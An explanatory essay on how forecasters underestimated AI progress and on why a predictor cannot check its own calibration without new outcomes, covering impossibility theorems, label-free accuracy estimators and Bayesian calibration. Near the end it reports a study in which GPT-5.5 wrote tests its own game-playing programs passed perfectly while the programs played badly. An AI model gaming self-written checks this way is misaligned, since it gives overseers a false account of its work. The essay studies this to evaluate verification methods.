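Both groups underestimated how well AI would do. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
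| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. These errors are weaker evidence about calibration than the AI errors, because a median can be far off even if the forecaster gave a suitably wide range.

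Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

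The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Most of the questions therefore tested forecasters in a stable environment, where a rule that predicts no change does very well. That rule would have failed on all four AI outcomes. A forecaster's overall score can hide the same weakness. The superforecasters matched the experts overall but gave the AI outcomes less than half the probability that the experts did. Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks, so it is little help in choosing whose estimates to believe.

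### How much four misses prove

The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening was about 1 in 32,000. The same calculation for the experts gives about 1 in 500. All four happened, so under the assumption of independence, the superforecasters were almost certainly miscalibrated.

But the outcomes were not independent, because all four depended on how fast AI improved. A model that is much better at mathematics is probably better at exam questions too. If the outcomes were as dependent as possible, so that the least likely one happened only when the others did, the chance of all four would have been 2.3%.

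Suppose a superforecaster thought AI had a 10% chance of advancing quickly and a 90% chance of advancing slowly. The probabilities below are invented, but when combined they match the superforecasters' figures, apart from rounding.

| Outcome | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 80% | 1.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 60% | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 90% | 12.3% | 20.1% |
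| Olympiad gold | 20% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

Suppose also that the outcomes are independent given the speed of progress. The slow case adds almost nothing, so the chance of all four is about 10% × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.9%. That is roughly 280 times the figure for independent outcomes, even though the individual forecasts are the same. On this reading, the superforecasters made one mistake, or had one piece of bad luck, about the speed of AI progress, and it counted against them on all four questions.

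If the errors on any two of n questions have a correlation of r, the questions are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones for estimating a forecaster's average error. With a correlation of 0.5, four questions are worth 1.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 2, and adding more never raises the total above 1/r, which here is 2. A change in the environment pushes many errors in the same direction at once, so the effective sample size for judging how a forecaster copes with change is close to the number of changes she has lived through, however many questions she answered.

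The same limit applies to asking more people, because averaging cannot remove errors they share. This is also true of ensembles of networks. The superforecasters' estimate of 2.3%, for example, already came from a group.

### Did the environment change?

Four dependent misses are too little evidence to tell whether AI progress changed in a way good forecasters didn't expect or whether they had been underestimating it all along. Earlier forecasts suggest that at least some of the underestimation predates those misses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were furthest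 off. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, so better forecasts were possible with the evidence available at the time.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published an influential forecast of when AI would match human abilities, based on how much computation it would need and when developers would have that much. The forecast centered on the 2050s, which now looks about 20 years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to one number, the rate at which better algorithms make computation go further. Cotra had put it at about 30% a year, while later data indicated about 200%. Over ten years, a 30% rate multiplies the value of computation by 14, and a 200% rate multiplies it by 59,000.

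Cotra had written that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source measured progress on an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the easy improvements, and progress at the frontier was faster. The forecast would have been wrong even if nothing had changed after 2020, because she had applied a rate from one kind of problem to another.

Some forecasters did well over the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the coming year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were also very close on a test of machine learning research, a little too high on one of software engineering, and too low on one of computer use. Their only large miss among the five benchmarks was on cybersecurity,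 where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

These forecasters were far from typical, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Those who expected slower long-run progress did about as well as the rest, so the group's success probably owed more to forecasting only one year ahead than to expecting fast progress. Even this group expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed from recent growth rates that revenue would double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold.

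### A change seen from inside

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) describes forecasting AI progress while the trend was changing. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, but he explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts were often about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they turned out too low because the faster pace continued.

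Splitting the difference between the old and new trends was reasonable. Suppose the old trend leads to a score of 20%, the new one leads to 60%, and each is equally likely to continue. A forecast of 40% is then the best single number by the usual measure, squared error, but it will be wrong by about 20 points either way. A calibrated forecaster would give a range wide enough to include both scores. Anyone who gave a narrow range around 40% would be overconfident, even though the center was well chosen.

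Todd was also a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and most of the panel predicted even lower scores. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of the five formal forecasts Todd graded, three had outcomes within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too low.

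Uncertainty about the trend explains only part of this. The Epoch AI respondents had forecast FrontierMath almost exactly right months before Todd made his forecast, so the evidence for the faster pace was already usable. Todd says he also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and thinks his forecasts improved afterwards. The corrections took most of a year, even though new benchmark results kept arriving. A lender waiting for defaults, or someone forecasting wars, would get far less feedback.

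LEAP's forecasts suggest that many people still assumed the old pace of progress. From April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast the "time horizon" AI would reach by the end of the year on a test by the evaluation group METR. The horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5.

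Those forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, the long-run average METR had reported in 2025. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Nearly all the progress that panelists had expected to take most of a year had appeared within three weeks. The panelists had taken some account of the news, since both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier.

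### One surprise in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, with a proof that a computer could check, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*.

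If the researchers thought the problem was equally likely to be solved in any year that it remained open, their median of 2054 implies about a 5% chance in the first two years, so it doesn't rule out 2026. Other forecasters gave similar figures. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2027. The panel's median for 2040 was 60%.

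All these people were forecasting essentially the same event, so their errors count as roughly one surprise. That surprise is stronger evidence when combined with Steinhardt's experiment and the 2022 tournament, where forecasters erred in the same direction on different questions in different years. The simplest explanation for all these errors is that forecasters had long been too cautious in predicting AI progress, and that progress then sped up and made their errors larger.

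### The revisions of 2026

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters publicly changed their minds, including members of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' warnings that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year.

By January 2026 the group expected AI to be able to write software on its own in the early 2030s instead of 2027, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Later that year, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved its dates only slightly earlier and wrote that with better modeling and evidence they "feel somewhat more confident". Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress nearly twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's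 contribution. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, moved his median date for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Another member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of acceleration like that seen in 2026 at only about 4%.

Even well-calibrated forecasters can make large revisions, because they should change their minds when they learn something important, and a 4% event should happen once in 25 times. But if someone can predict the direction of the next revision, that is a bad sign, because the forecaster should have made it already. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi complains that the companies' own accounts of their progress had justified much of the November revision months earlier. If so, the forecasters were slow to respond to a change they could have seen.

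Forecasters also tend to revise their estimates in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the dates that well-known forecasters gave for AI with general human abilities. The dates mostly moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. In early 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as the largest reason for its November update. Agreement among forecasters who read the same report is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of forecasters who reached their estimates independently.

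The new dates could be wrong in the other direction. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in practice than the best-known forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Forecasters who have learned over years that benchmark scores rise faster than they expect may now be applying that lesson to work that the benchmarks don't represent well.

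## Why a predictor cannot measure its own calibration without outcomes

Forecasters learned how badly they had underestimated AI progress when the results came in, and a lender learns that his model has stopped working when borrowers default. A check that used only the predictor's inputs and internal workings could warn them earlier. Many such checks exist and often work, but none can be right in every environment, however well designed.

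### The argument

1. The verdict of a self-check depends only on the predictor's inputs, outputs and internal workings, and on old data.
2. Two new environments can agree on all of these while the predictor is calibrated in one and miscalibrated in the other.
3. The check therefore gives the same verdict in both environments, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

The first premise is the definition of a self-check, so the conclusion follows if the second premise is true. Adding randomness to the check doesn't help, because the check still has the same chance of each verdict in both environments. If the only verdicts are yes and no, its chances of being wrong in the two environments add up to 100%.

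The simplest example of the second premise is a change that affects only the relationship between inputs and outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why monitoring inputs cannot detect such a change. The inputs keep the same distribution, so anything a monitor calculates from them does too. A fixed model's outputs and internal activity depend only on its inputs, so their distributions also stay the same.

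The same change in the inputs can have several causes, and these can affect calibration very differently. Detecting the change is therefore not enough to measure calibration without outcomes.

### Three environments with the same inputs

Suppose a spam filter looks only at whether an email contains a link. Of 1,000 old emails, 500 had a link, and 450 of those were spam. Of the other 500, 100 were spam. The filter therefore gives emails with links a 90% chance of being spam and the rest a 20% chance, and it blocks the emails with links. It is perfectly calibrated on the old emails and makes the wrong decision on 15% of them.

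Then the share of emails with links falls to 30%. Here are three possible explanations:

- **Links become less common.** An email with a link is as likely to be spam as before, and so is an email without one. This is covariate shift, and both of the filter's probabilities are still right. It is wrong about 10% of the emails with links and 20% of the others, so its error rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%.
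- **There is less spam.** Spam and ordinary mail each look the same as before, so this is label shift. Among the old emails, 82% of the spam (450 of 550) and 11% of the ordinary mail (50 of 450) had links. The only mixture that puts links in 30% of emails is about 27% spam and 73% ordinary mail. The chance of spam is then about 73% for an email with a link and 7% for one without.
- **Spammers remove their links.** There is as much spam as before, but 200 of the 450 spam messages that would have had links no longer do. This leaves 250 spam messages among the 300 emails with links, and 300 among the 700 without. The same evidence now means something different, so this is concept shift.

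| | Old emails | Links become less common | Less spam | Spammers remove links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with links, per 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| True chance of spam, with link | 90% | 90% | 73% | 83% |
| True chance of spam, no link | 20% | 20% | 7% | 43% |
| Filter's error rate | 15% | 17% | 13% | 35% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

In all three new environments, the filter receives 300 emails with links, which it gives a probability of 90%, and 700 without, which it gives 20%. Its internal calculations are also the same in all three. A monitor would correctly detect that the inputs have changed, but it would do so whether or not the filter was still calibrated.

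The error rate and the calibration error can also move in opposite directions. When there is less spam, the filter makes fewer mistakes than it did on the old emails, but its probabilities are wrong.

These are only three of the possibilities, because any pair of true spam rates would fit the inputs. If none of the emails with links were spam and all the others were, the calibration error would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83. So the filter's calibration error could be anything from 0 to 0.83. Someone could start to find out which environment the filter was in by reading a hundred of the new emails with links, but this would mean collecting outcomes.

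### What someone would need to know

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows when we can calculate a classifier's accuracy in a new environment without new outcomes. It assumes we know everything about the old environment and exactly how often each input appears in the new one. Proposition 1 states that we can then determine the accuracy of any given classifier only if our knowledge and assumptions also determine the probability of each outcome given each input in the new environment.

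If only one set of chances is possible, she can calculate the accuracy. If two sets are possible, they disagree about some inputs. A classifier could answer "no" on the inputs where the first set makes "yes" more likely than the second set does, and "yes" where the first set makes it less likely. This classifier would make more errors if the first set is correct, so she can't determine its accuracy without knowing which set is correct.

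Checking a predictor is therefore no easier, in general, than building the best possible one. Someone who knew the chance of each outcome given each input could use those chances as her predictions. The result covers classifiers in general, though, and a particular classifier may happen to have the same accuracy in every environment the person checking it considers possible.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the result with a covariate shift and a label shift that produce the same inputs, as in the first two explanations for the spam filter's emails. A method that gives the right error rate for one shift must give the wrong rate for the other.

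Assuming covariate shift means assuming that the chance of each outcome given the input has not changed. This solves the problem for the spam filter, which has only two possible inputs, both of which occurred many times in the old environment. It isn't enough when the new inputs did not occur in the old environment. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points on a line. All the old cases lie at odd-numbered positions and have the outcome 0. The new cases lie at the even-numbered positions in between. If the positions are close together, the old and new inputs are spread along the line in almost the same way.

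The new cases could all have the outcome 0 or all have the outcome 1. Both possibilities count as covariate shift, because no position appears in both environments, so none has changed its outcome. Any rule learned from the old outcomes and the new inputs has error rates under the two possibilities that add up to 100%. For example, a rule that misclassifies 30% of the new cases under one possibility misclassifies 70% under the other. Every rule therefore has an error rate of at least 50% under one of them. Collecting more old outcomes or more new inputs doesn't change this.

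As in the example, photographs and loan applications almost never repeat exactly. Learning about a new photograph from old ones therefore requires the further assumption that similar inputs have similar outcomes, in a sense of "similar" that suits the task. Ben-David and colleagues point out that learning can succeed if the inputs are distributed similarly and some simple rule works well in both environments. But nobody can check whether such a rule exists without outcomes from the new environment.

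The same paper shows that a standard correction for covariate shift can make a classifier much less accurate. The correction gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs. It reduces the classifier's error rate from 100% to almost zero in one of the paper's examples, but raises it from zero to almost 100% in another. The old data and the new inputs are the same in both examples, so a user could not tell from them whether to apply the correction.

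### How wrong a self-check can be

According to Theorem 7 of *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), every method that estimates expected calibration error without outcomes has an average error of at least 0.5 in some environment. (The bound is lower if the gap between confidence and accuracy can change only very slowly from one confidence level to the next.) The proof compares an environment in which the predictor is perfectly calibrated with one in which its accuracy differs from its confidence by 1 at every level. The calibration error is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The method has the same evidence in both, so it gives the same estimate, which must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

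However, most predictors could never be in the second environment. Wang defines the gap as accuracy minus confidence, so a predictor with 90% confidence would have to be right 190% of the time. The proof needs an environment that can exist. For a predictor that always gives 90%, the worst possible environment is one in which it is never right, where its calibration error is 0.9. In an environment where it is right 90% of the time, the error is 0, so any estimate made without outcomes must be off by at least 0.45 in one of the two.

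In general, the unavoidable error is half the largest calibration error the predictor could have. For a predictor that always gives the same confidence p, that is half of p or half of 1 − p, whichever is larger. It ranges from 0.25 for a predictor that always gives 50% to 0.5 for one that is always certain. For the spam filter, it is 0.83/2, or about 0.42.

Anyone can achieve this bound without examining how the predictor works. If the predictor always gives 90%, its calibration error is between 0 and 0.9, so a guess of 0.45 is never off by more than 0.45. In the worst case, no self-check does better than this fixed guess.

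Wang shows in a corollary that the same reasoning applies to small drops in accuracy, not just to a predictor that becomes wrong every time. Suppose the answers a predictor gives with 90% confidence are now right either 90% or 80% of the time. Any estimate of that rate made without outcomes must be off by at least 5 percentage points in one of the two cases. A hospital may care a great deal whether the chance of a wrong diagnosis is 10% or 20%, and it cannot find out from the predictor's self-check.

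Wang says these results show that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration. That is too strong, since the theorem covers only the worst case, as Wang acknowledges later in the paper. Wang also tested language models and found that their confidence usually had no statistically significant correlation with the size of their calibration gap. This adds little support, because the tests may simply have been too small to detect a correlation. For three models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the correlations were between 0.39 and 0.53, which is far from zero.

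In practice, the evidence may look slightly different when a predictor is failing, and a check can use that difference. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that allows for this. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any observable event's probability between two situations. The distance is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both situations and 1 if it always reveals which one is real.

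Let a be the chance that a check approves a sound predictor and b the chance that it approves a faulty one. The check wrongly rejects sound predictors with probability 1 − a and wrongly accepts faulty ones with probability b. These add up to 1 − (a − b). Approval is itself an observable event, so a − b can't be larger than the total variation distance. Therefore:

false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

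For the spam filter the distance is 0, so the two rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. If the distance were 0.3, they would add up to at least 0.7, so at least one would be 0.35 or more. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that rank shares. If only the link between inputs and returns has changed, no way of combining the models' uncertainty scores can detect the change better than chance.

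### The price of a guarantee

A predictor can allow for its own uncertainty by giving a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. This prediction set is meant to contain the true answer with a chosen frequency, called its coverage. With outcomes from the new environment, a developer can make the sets just large enough to reach, say, 90% coverage. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) shows how much a developer must give up to guarantee coverage without those outcomes.

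Suppose there are K possible answers, and a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every environment that has the observed inputs. By Doula's theorem, the method's sets must contain at least (1 − α)K answers on average in the worst case. With 100 possible answers and 90% coverage, that is at least 90 answers, and a set of that size is almost useless.

The proof uses an environment in which the outcome is independent of the input and all K answers are equally likely. A set of s answers contains the true one with probability s/K, so s must average at least (1 − α)K. The method can't distinguish this environment from a normal one with the same inputs and old data, so it must use equally large sets in both.

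Collecting more unlabelled inputs does not make up for missing outcomes. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for a stricter guarantee, which requires the chosen coverage for every type of outcome separately. Suppose an image model receives clear and blurry pictures, and it rates "dog" as a poor fit for all the blurry ones. Its prediction sets for blurry pictures can leave out "dog" if all the dogs are in clear pictures, but must include it if many of them are in blurry ones. Even an unlimited supply of unlabelled pictures would not reveal where the dogs are, so a method that guarantees coverage in both cases must use needlessly large sets in one of them.

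Both papers allow for much better results when the old and new environments are related in a known way. Doula's method uses pairs of inputs that show the same thing before and after a change, such as a clean image and a distorted copy. It learns to convert old inputs into new ones, so that the old outcomes can be used with the converted inputs. On distorted images with 100 classes, it reached 89% coverage with sets of about 37 answers, as good as a method that used new outcomes. Coverage fell noticeably short in only 11 of 328 tests. A more cautious version corrected all 11, but its sets were on average 1.82 times as large. This version assumes that when the new images are harder for the model than the converted ones, the model's visible uncertainty is correspondingly higher. Doula notes that shifts that don't affect such signals are very difficult to detect without outcomes.

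### Why self-checks often work

The impossibility theorems show that bad environments exist, but not how common they are. Researchers have developed many methods for estimating accuracy without new outcomes, and some have done well on a wide range of tests.

The simplest method uses the model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) proves that this estimate is right on average if the model is calibrated in the new environment, and reports that the estimate's errors often rose in proportion to the calibration error. This guarantee assumes that the model is still calibrated, which is what a self-check is supposed to find out. The spam filter is 90% confident about the emails it blocks and 80% confident about the ones it lets through, and its average confidence is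 83% in each new environment. Its true accuracy is 83% if links have become less common, 87% if there is less spam, and 65% if spammers have removed their links.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced, is usually more accurate. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the share the model got right. Suppose a model got 85% of the old cases right, and 85% of them had a confidence above 0.7. If 60% of the new cases are above 0.7, the estimated accuracy on them is 60%.

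The table gives the average errors of three methods in percentage points. The middle method trains two copies of a model and estimates the error rate by how often they disagree. Garg and colleagues first applied temperature scaling to the models, fitting it to old data.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement between copies | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
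| CIFAR-10, artificial distortions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

In the last two rows, the models sorted living things into 17 broad classes. Thresholded confidence was off by about 4 points when the classes contained the same kinds of living thing as in training, and by 11 when they contained new kinds, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. In a similar test with new kinds of objects, it was off by 18.

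More recent methods also do well in their authors' tests. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues correct confidence separately for each class and report accurate performance estimates across a range of changes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes a method whose estimates of a radar detector's error rate were mostly within 0.1 of the true rate. The method uses the mix of outcomes in the training data as its reference, so its estimates could be wrong if that mix changed.

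Even a correct estimate of accuracy would not show that a predictor is calibrated, because overconfidence in some predictions and underconfidence in others cancel in an average. The difference between average confidence and accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on the calibration error. When there is less spam, the filter's average confidence is 4 points below its accuracy, but its calibration error is 14 points.

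A cautious user may prefer an upper limit on the error rate to a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier methods usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when accuracy was low. Their method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on old cases and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. Apart from a margin for sampling error, the upper limit is the original's error rate on old cases plus the increase in disagreement between old and new cases. If the original was wrong on 10% of old cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old cases and 27% of new ones, the limit is 10% + (27% − 2%) = 35%.

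The limit holds if the original classifier's disagreement with the true outcomes has not risen by more than its disagreement with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this assumption reasonable because the critic is trained to disagree with the classifier, while the true outcomes are not chosen that way. The limit held in almost all of their tests, and the few exceptions involved one type of model.

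For the spam filter, the most damaging critic disagrees with it on every email without a link. Those are 70% of the new emails and 50% of the old ones, so the limit is 15% + 20% = 35%. It holds in all three new environments, but only barely when spammers remove their links. If spammers had removed 250 links and ordinary senders had added 50, the limit would still be 35%, because 300 emails would still have links, but the filter would be wrong about 45% of all emails. Spammers do choose their messages to defeat filters, so there is much less reason to trust the limit here than for, say, a new camera.

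*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents another method based on disagreement, this one with a guarantee against false alarms. It is for models that make predictions from tables of data. The method briefly retrains part of the model to reverse its own predictions on new cases while still predicting some old cases correctly. This tends to be easier when the new cases are unlike the old ones, so the method raises an alarm if the retrained model does unusually well on the old cases. The method performed at least as well as 15 others at detecting harmful changes on 14 datasets.

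The guarantee limits how often the alarm goes off when the distribution of inputs is unchanged. The alarm will therefore almost never go off if only the link between inputs and outcomes changes, however much worse the predictions become. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the method can detect sufficiently extreme shifts, but the condition for their proof did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. So the evidence that the method detects moderate shifts comes from tests.

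Good test results are a reason to trust these methods, but like a predictor's own record, they are evidence only about conditions similar to those tested. Many of the tests use blurred images or images from new cameras, and few involve economic crashes.

### Assumptions that inputs cannot confirm

Every method that estimates accuracy without new outcomes assumes something about how the environment changed. The most common assumption, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is covariate shift. Under this assumption, reweighting the old emails gives the spam filter's new error rate. The share of emails with links has fallen from 50% to 30%, so each old email with a link counts as 0.6 emails and each of the others as 1.4. The filter's 50 old errors on emails with links become 30, and its 100 other errors become 140, for a total of 170 errors per 1,000 emails,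 or 17%.

Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead. Spam has fallen from 55% to about 27% of emails, so each old spam message counts as about 0.49 and each ordinary email as about 1.63. With these weights, the same errors give an error rate of about 13%. Some researchers use a looser assumption called sparse joint shift, in which the outcome and a few features may change together, as long as the other features keep the same relationship to them. This assumption still excludes many kinds of change.

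The arithmetic is correct under each assumption, but the inputs don't show which assumption holds. They can sometimes rule one out. Under label shift alone, the share of emails with links must lie between 11% (the figure for ordinary mail) and 82% (the figure for spam), so a share of 5% would rule it out. That would not confirm covariate shift, because countless other environments could also produce a 5% share.

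The same problem affects systems that try to adapt to gradual change while rejecting contaminated data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that gradual change and contamination can produce identical inputs, and concludes that any method without outcomes needs some assumption to tell them apart. Corrections to confidence also depend on such assumptions. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) describes a correction for graph neural networks that needs no new outcomes, but the correction is only as reliable as the accuracy estimate the user supplies.

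Knowledge of the world can make one assumption much more plausible than another. Suppose an administrator knows that a popular email program has just stopped adding links to signatures, so she thinks the fall in links is three times as likely to come from the covariate shift in the table as from the label shift. Her estimate may be reasonable, but both shifts produce the same distribution of inputs, so a million more unlabeled emails should not change it.

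### More computation and second opinions

A more powerful check can extract more of the information in its evidence, but it can't add any. Wang points out that the impossibility proof holds even if the check uses any signal from the model, including the model's parameters and training data, because these are the same in both environments. Knowing how the model works helps only if it rules out some possible environments.

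The same holds for asking a language model a question many times and checking whether its answers agree. This can reveal that the model is guessing, since guesses tend to vary. But if the model learned a fact that is no longer true, it may give the same outdated answer every time.

A second model can help if it has information the tested model lacks. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the tested model's predictions with those of a foundation model and measures how far the tested model agrees with the result. This gave consistently better accuracy estimates than methods that rely on the tested model alone. The foundation model was trained on much broader data, so it could recognize some inputs that were new to the tested model. But its training data is also from the past, so after a change that affects both models,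 they may agree and both be wrong.

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, especially when no answer key exists. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate the quality of both the models and the judges from the judges' comparisons alone. Their method produced rankings closer to human preferences than treating all judges equally did. But the method depends on a statistical model of how judges behave, and they warn that if an evaluation combines judgments the wrong way, more data can make it "more confidently wrong".

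Guo, Cao and colleagues compared more self-checking with a small amount of outside evidence. Language models wrote programs to play Atari games, revised them over ten rounds, and wrote the tests that decided whether each new version was good enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ended with a perfect score on its own tests for all five games. But its Pong program lost every point, and its Breakout program averaged 7.4 points, compared with 30.5 for a human.

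The researchers then tried two stricter rules for the self-written tests on Breakout. One let the model change its tests only by making them harder, and the other required each program to beat a trivial one. GPT-5.5's programs did no better under either rule, averaging 7.2 and 5.4 points. In another version, the researchers ran each new program on hidden games and told the model only whether they had accepted it. GPT-5.5's average rose to 15.2, and the other five models in this comparison also did better than with no protection. The improvement came from a single yes or no per round, based on how the programs played, though each model had only three runs and the results varied widely.

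## Why a consistent Bayesian is certain of its own calibration

Self-checks are limited because they use no new outcomes. A forecaster who learns every outcome the next day has much better evidence about her calibration. But if she reasons as probability theory requires, she is certain from the start that she will be calibrated in the long run, and no record of failure can make her doubt it.

A forecaster is coherent if her probabilities obey the laws of probability and she updates them by conditioning. When she conditions on an observation, she adopts the probabilities she had previously assigned on the assumption that she would observe it. The usual argument for coherence uses bets. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Whatever the weather,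 she spends $1.20 and gets back $1. Coherence prevents guaranteed losses like this one, but coherent probabilities can still be very inaccurate.

### Dawid's theorem

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, imagines a forecaster who every day, forever, gives a probability that it will rain the next day. She forgets nothing, and before each forecast she learns what has happened since the last one, including whether it rained. She has a single probability distribution over every possible course of events, and each forecast is the probability it gives to rain, conditional on everything she has learned so far.

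To test her calibration, someone picks a set of days and compares her average forecast for those days with the share on which it rained. The tester can pick the days by any rule that uses only information available before each day's outcome, such as "every day with a forecast between 29% and 31%" or "every day after a wet day". The tester can't use "every day on which it rained", because the observed frequency would be 100% whatever she had forecast.

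Dawid proved that for any fair test set, the forecaster believes with probability 1 that if the set contains infinitely many days, the difference between her average forecast and the observed frequency shrinks to zero. He did not assume that the environment is stable or that the days are exchangeable.

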